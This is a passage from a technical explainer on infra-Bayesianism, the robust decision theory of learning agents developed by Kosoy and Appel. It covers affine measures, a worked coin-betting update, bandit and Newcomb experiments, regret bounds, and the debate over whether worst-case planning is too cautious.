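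Löhr and colleagues first apply the threshold to two categories whose true probabilities are known to be 80 and 20 per cent. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the category that occurs, and the threshold is 0.5. The best prediction is then about 61 and 39 per cent. Lowering the first probability from 80 to 61 per cent raises the loss if the more common category occurs, but only to the threshold, and losses up to the threshold do not count. The loss if the rarer category occurs falls from 1.61 to 0.93. With a set of distributions instead of known probabilities, the method protects against errors in the estimates as well as against rare outcomes. In tests on classification, shifted data and reinforcement learning, it reliably avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance.

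## An agent that plans against every environment it cannot rule out

The bank's concave operators drop homogeneity and superadditivity but keep constant additivity. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, also drops constant additivity, which lets its agents update without ever reversing a plan.

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over a list of hypotheses about its environment, and its usual guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism for cases where that assumption fails (AXRP, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022). Diffractor (Appel's pen name) writes in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that it must fail for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. It can fail even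 with two learners. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, and then at least one player faces an opponent who is not on the list.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb 2025) gives the example of a learner that assumes coin tosses are independent and all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. Suppose that every second toss in fact lands tails, and that the others land heads about half the time in no pattern the learner can compute. The learner's probability of heads settles near 1/4 for every toss, and it never learns that every second toss is certain to land tails.

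An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which every second coin toss lands tails. A ticket that pays 1 dollar on tails then has lower expectation 1 for those tosses and 0 for the others. The agent can learn this property without ever having a full description of the sequence.

The agent follows a policy, a rule that specifies what to do after every possible history. Each policy is a gamble whose payoff depends on the environment, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. This is maxmin expected utility applied to whole policies.

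### Scaled measures with offsets

Kosoy and Appel replace each probability measure by a pair, which they call an affine measure. It consists of a measure μ multiplied by a scale λ ≥ 0, and a constant offset b ≥ 0. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a gamble X is the infimum over a set of such pairs:

E(X) = inf [λE_μ(X) + b]

If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is an ordinary lower expectation. In general, the operator has four properties:

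- It is monotone.
- It is concave, like the bank's operators.
- It is normalised: E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1.
- It is uniformly continuous: a small enough change in the payoffs changes the value only slightly, whatever the gamble.

Conversely, every operator with these properties comes from a set of affine measures. For lower expectations, continuity follows from monotonicity and constant additivity, but here it has to be an axiom. For example, a rule that assigns 0 to a sure payoff of 0 and 1 to every larger sure payoff is monotone, concave and normalised, but it jumps at 0, so no set of affine measures produces it.

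For an example with two states, let a gamble pay x in one state and y in the other, and let

E(x, y) = min(2x, 0.5 + 0.5y)

One affine measure has a scale of 2 on the first state and no offset. The other has a scale of 0.5 on the second state and an offset of 0.5. Constant payoffs are enough to show which of the usual rules fail.

| Sure payoff | 2x | 0.5 + 0.5y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
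| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A sure payoff of 0.2 has value 0.4, and a sure payoff of 0.4 has value 0.7. Adding a sure 0.2 to the first payoff raises its value by 0.3 instead of 0.2, so constant additivity fails. Doubling the payoff multiplies its value by 1.75 instead of 2, so positive homogeneity fails. Superadditivity also fails, because two gambles worth 0.4 each are worth only 0.7 together. A bettor who treated these values as buying prices would pay 0.4 for a sure 0.2 and be certain to lose, so Walley's interpretation no longer applies and the values serve only to rank plans.

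With scales alone, as in min(3x, y), the operator is homogeneous and superadditive but not constant additive. Adding a sure 0.1 to the gamble (0.1, 0.9) raises its value by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6. With offsets alone, as in min(x + 0.5, y), the operator is constant additive but not homogeneous. Doubling the gamble (0, 0.5) to (0, 1) leaves its value at 0.5. Such an offset is the same as the penalty on a measure in the bank's capital requirement.

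### Carrying a bet through the update

Diffractor explains the offset with a bet on a fair coin. The agent sees the result, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. It does not assign probabilities to the environments.

| Coin | Agent's word | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0.1 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
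| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

(Diffractor's version has 0 where the table has 0.1. The change turns a tie into a strict reversal.)

If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" is at least as good as saying "heads" in both environments, which leaves two sensible plans. Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its lower expectation is 0.5. Matching the coin has an expected reward of 1 in COPY and 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS, so its lower expectation is 0.3. The agent therefore plans to say "tails" every time.

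Now the coin lands heads. If it conditions each environment separately, the agent finds a worst case of 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so it abandons the plan, as the friend of prisoner a did.

The infra-Bayesian update has three steps:

1. Keep only the part of each measure where the coin lands heads. Heads has probability 0.5 in both environments, so both scales fall from 1 to 0.5.
2. Add to each offset the reward that the plan earns if the coin lands tails, weighted by its probability. This is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.
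3. Normalise. If the agent's word now pays x in COPY and y in REVERSE HEADS, its value so far is min(0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y + 0.25). This gives a sure 0 the value 0.25 and a sure 1 the value 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 gives min(x + 0.5, y).

Saying "heads" is now worth min(1.5, 0.1) = 0.1 and saying "tails" is worth min(0.5, 1) = 0.5, so the agent sticks to its plan. COPY matters less as a worst case because the plan does well in that environment when the coin lands tails.

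The same argument works for any observation. Fix what the agent would do on the other branches. Let m be the value of the whole plan if the observed branch pays 0, and M its value if that branch pays 1. The updated value of any way of continuing is

(value of the whole plan − m) / (M − m)

A continuation therefore has a higher updated value exactly when the whole plan that contains it had a higher value at the start. For a single probability measure, the offsets cancel and the update is Bayes' rule. If M equals m, nothing the agent does on this branch affects the worst case, and the update is undefined, just as conditioning on an event of probability 0 is undefined.

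With this update, the friend would still buy the ticket after the jailer names b, because buying completes the plan that was best beforehand.

The scales matter when the environments give the observation different probabilities. For example, the operator min(2x, 0.5 + 0.5y) arises when an observation has probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and the agent's reward without the observation would be 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The scales reflect how probable the observation was in each environment. Conditioning each measure separately discards this information, which is why the agent learned nothing about the coin from 99 tosses.

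This consistency requires the agent to know, when it updates, its own reward function and its plans for branches that did not occur. If it had planned to say "heads" after tails, the updated operator would be min(x, y + 0.5), and saying "heads" now would be the better choice, with a value of 0.6 rather than 0. Kosoy argues that rewards on a branch that didn't happen should still count, at least for a learning algorithm, because its designers judge its performance from the starting point.

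### Experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working version of such an agent and compares it with standard learners. The program stores only the corners of the set of affine measures, since the update before normalisation is linear and creates no new corners. With a single measure, the agent made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

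Most of the tests use bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a random reward. In one test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step in an unknown way. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. On average, it can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that pulls arm 1. However, the Bayesian baselines were certain that each probability was at a particular end of its range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

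Another test is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1 dollar, and an opaque box holds 10 dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor's accuracy is q, taking only the opaque box has an expected reward of 10q, and taking both has 11 − 10q. Taking one box is better when q is above 0.55, and the agent chose accordingly. The agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no set of environments to minimise over. The result comes from evaluating policies instead of single actions.

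Diffractor has a method that uses the infimum. The set contains one environment for each possible prediction, and any mismatch between the prediction and the agent's choice gives infinite reward, so the worst case is never a mismatch. With a perfect predictor, taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

The most informative test has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the order of the arms but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign probabilities to both. Some are greedy and pick the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which means they draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act as if it were true. Regret is the expected shortfall against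 the best policy for the actual world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
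| 1% | Greedy, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, but it avoids the disaster a very wrong prior causes. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. Pulling the worse arm 100 times in a row gives a regret of 40. If we treat the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent beats the greedy agent with the 1 per cent prior once more than about 6 per cent of worlds are risky.

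### How fast such an agent can learn

These experiments measure regret against an agent that knows the actual environment. When rewards can change adversarially, no learner can keep that kind of regret small. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead defines regret using lower expectations. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the pulled arm. Regret is the shortfall from the highest worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. In the test with the two ranges, that reward is 0.4 per pull, so always pulling arm 2 has no regret, whatever the adversary does.

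*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory of this kind of regret, based on how much a learner can lose under hypotheses whose predictions are close to its current estimate.

The newest bound, from Kosoy and Pathak, also accounts for computing time. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, an outcome might be two numbers whose averages must add up to an amount that depends on the arm, while the adversary chooses the split. A technical condition rules out equations whose solutions only graze the edge of the outcome ball.

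Kosoy and Pathak prove that a polynomial-time learner can keep its total regret over T rounds on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore falls to roughly a tenth when there are a hundred times as many rounds. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is a known lower bound.

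A simpler learner in the same paper shows how this works. It keeps a region of combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible, which starts very small. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise, it picks the arm with the best worst case within the region. After playing the arm for a block of rounds, it averages the outcomes and enlarges the region if the average lies outside it. Because the region starts small, the learner is optimistic at first and corrects itself only when the adversary does something new, so it need not learn about outcomes that the adversary never uses. With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, its regret is of order T^(2/3), which the main algorithm improves to √T.

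Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so fast learning of this kind seems to need quite special hypotheses. The bound covers only sets of ordinary probability measures and rounds that don't affect one another. It doesn't yet cover long plans, where the scales and offsets are needed.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The common objection to planning for the worst case is that the worst case can be arbitrarily far from what usually happens. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't plan those seconds around that possibility.

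Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent minimises only within each hypothesis and averages over hypotheses with an ordinary prior. One hypothesis can limit the probability of a stroke to a low value, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is right. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does has no influence on the agent's choices. With a prior weight of 5 per cent, such a hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. After an observation, the agent reweights each hypothesis by M − m, the difference the agent's actions can still make under that hypothesis, whereas Bayes' rule would use the probability of the observation. Kosoy also defends planning for the worst case because it guarantees that, if the environment satisfies a hypothesis the agent has learned, the agent gets at least the corresponding value in the long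 run. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee.

The reply is weaker for hypotheses under which caution helps a little. Suppose an adversary in a hostile world can use any energy the agent leaves unspent. Burning the energy is worth 0.5 in any world, while acting normally is worth 1 in a normal world and 0.2 in a hostile one. The agent acts normally only if its prior for the normal world is above 0.375. Whether it is over-cautious depends on a prior probability, which the theory was meant to do without. The agent in the trap experiment had no such prior, and as a result its regret in the safe worlds was about 40. With a prior for risky worlds, it would have behaved like the Bayesian agents and had the same losses when the prior was wrong.
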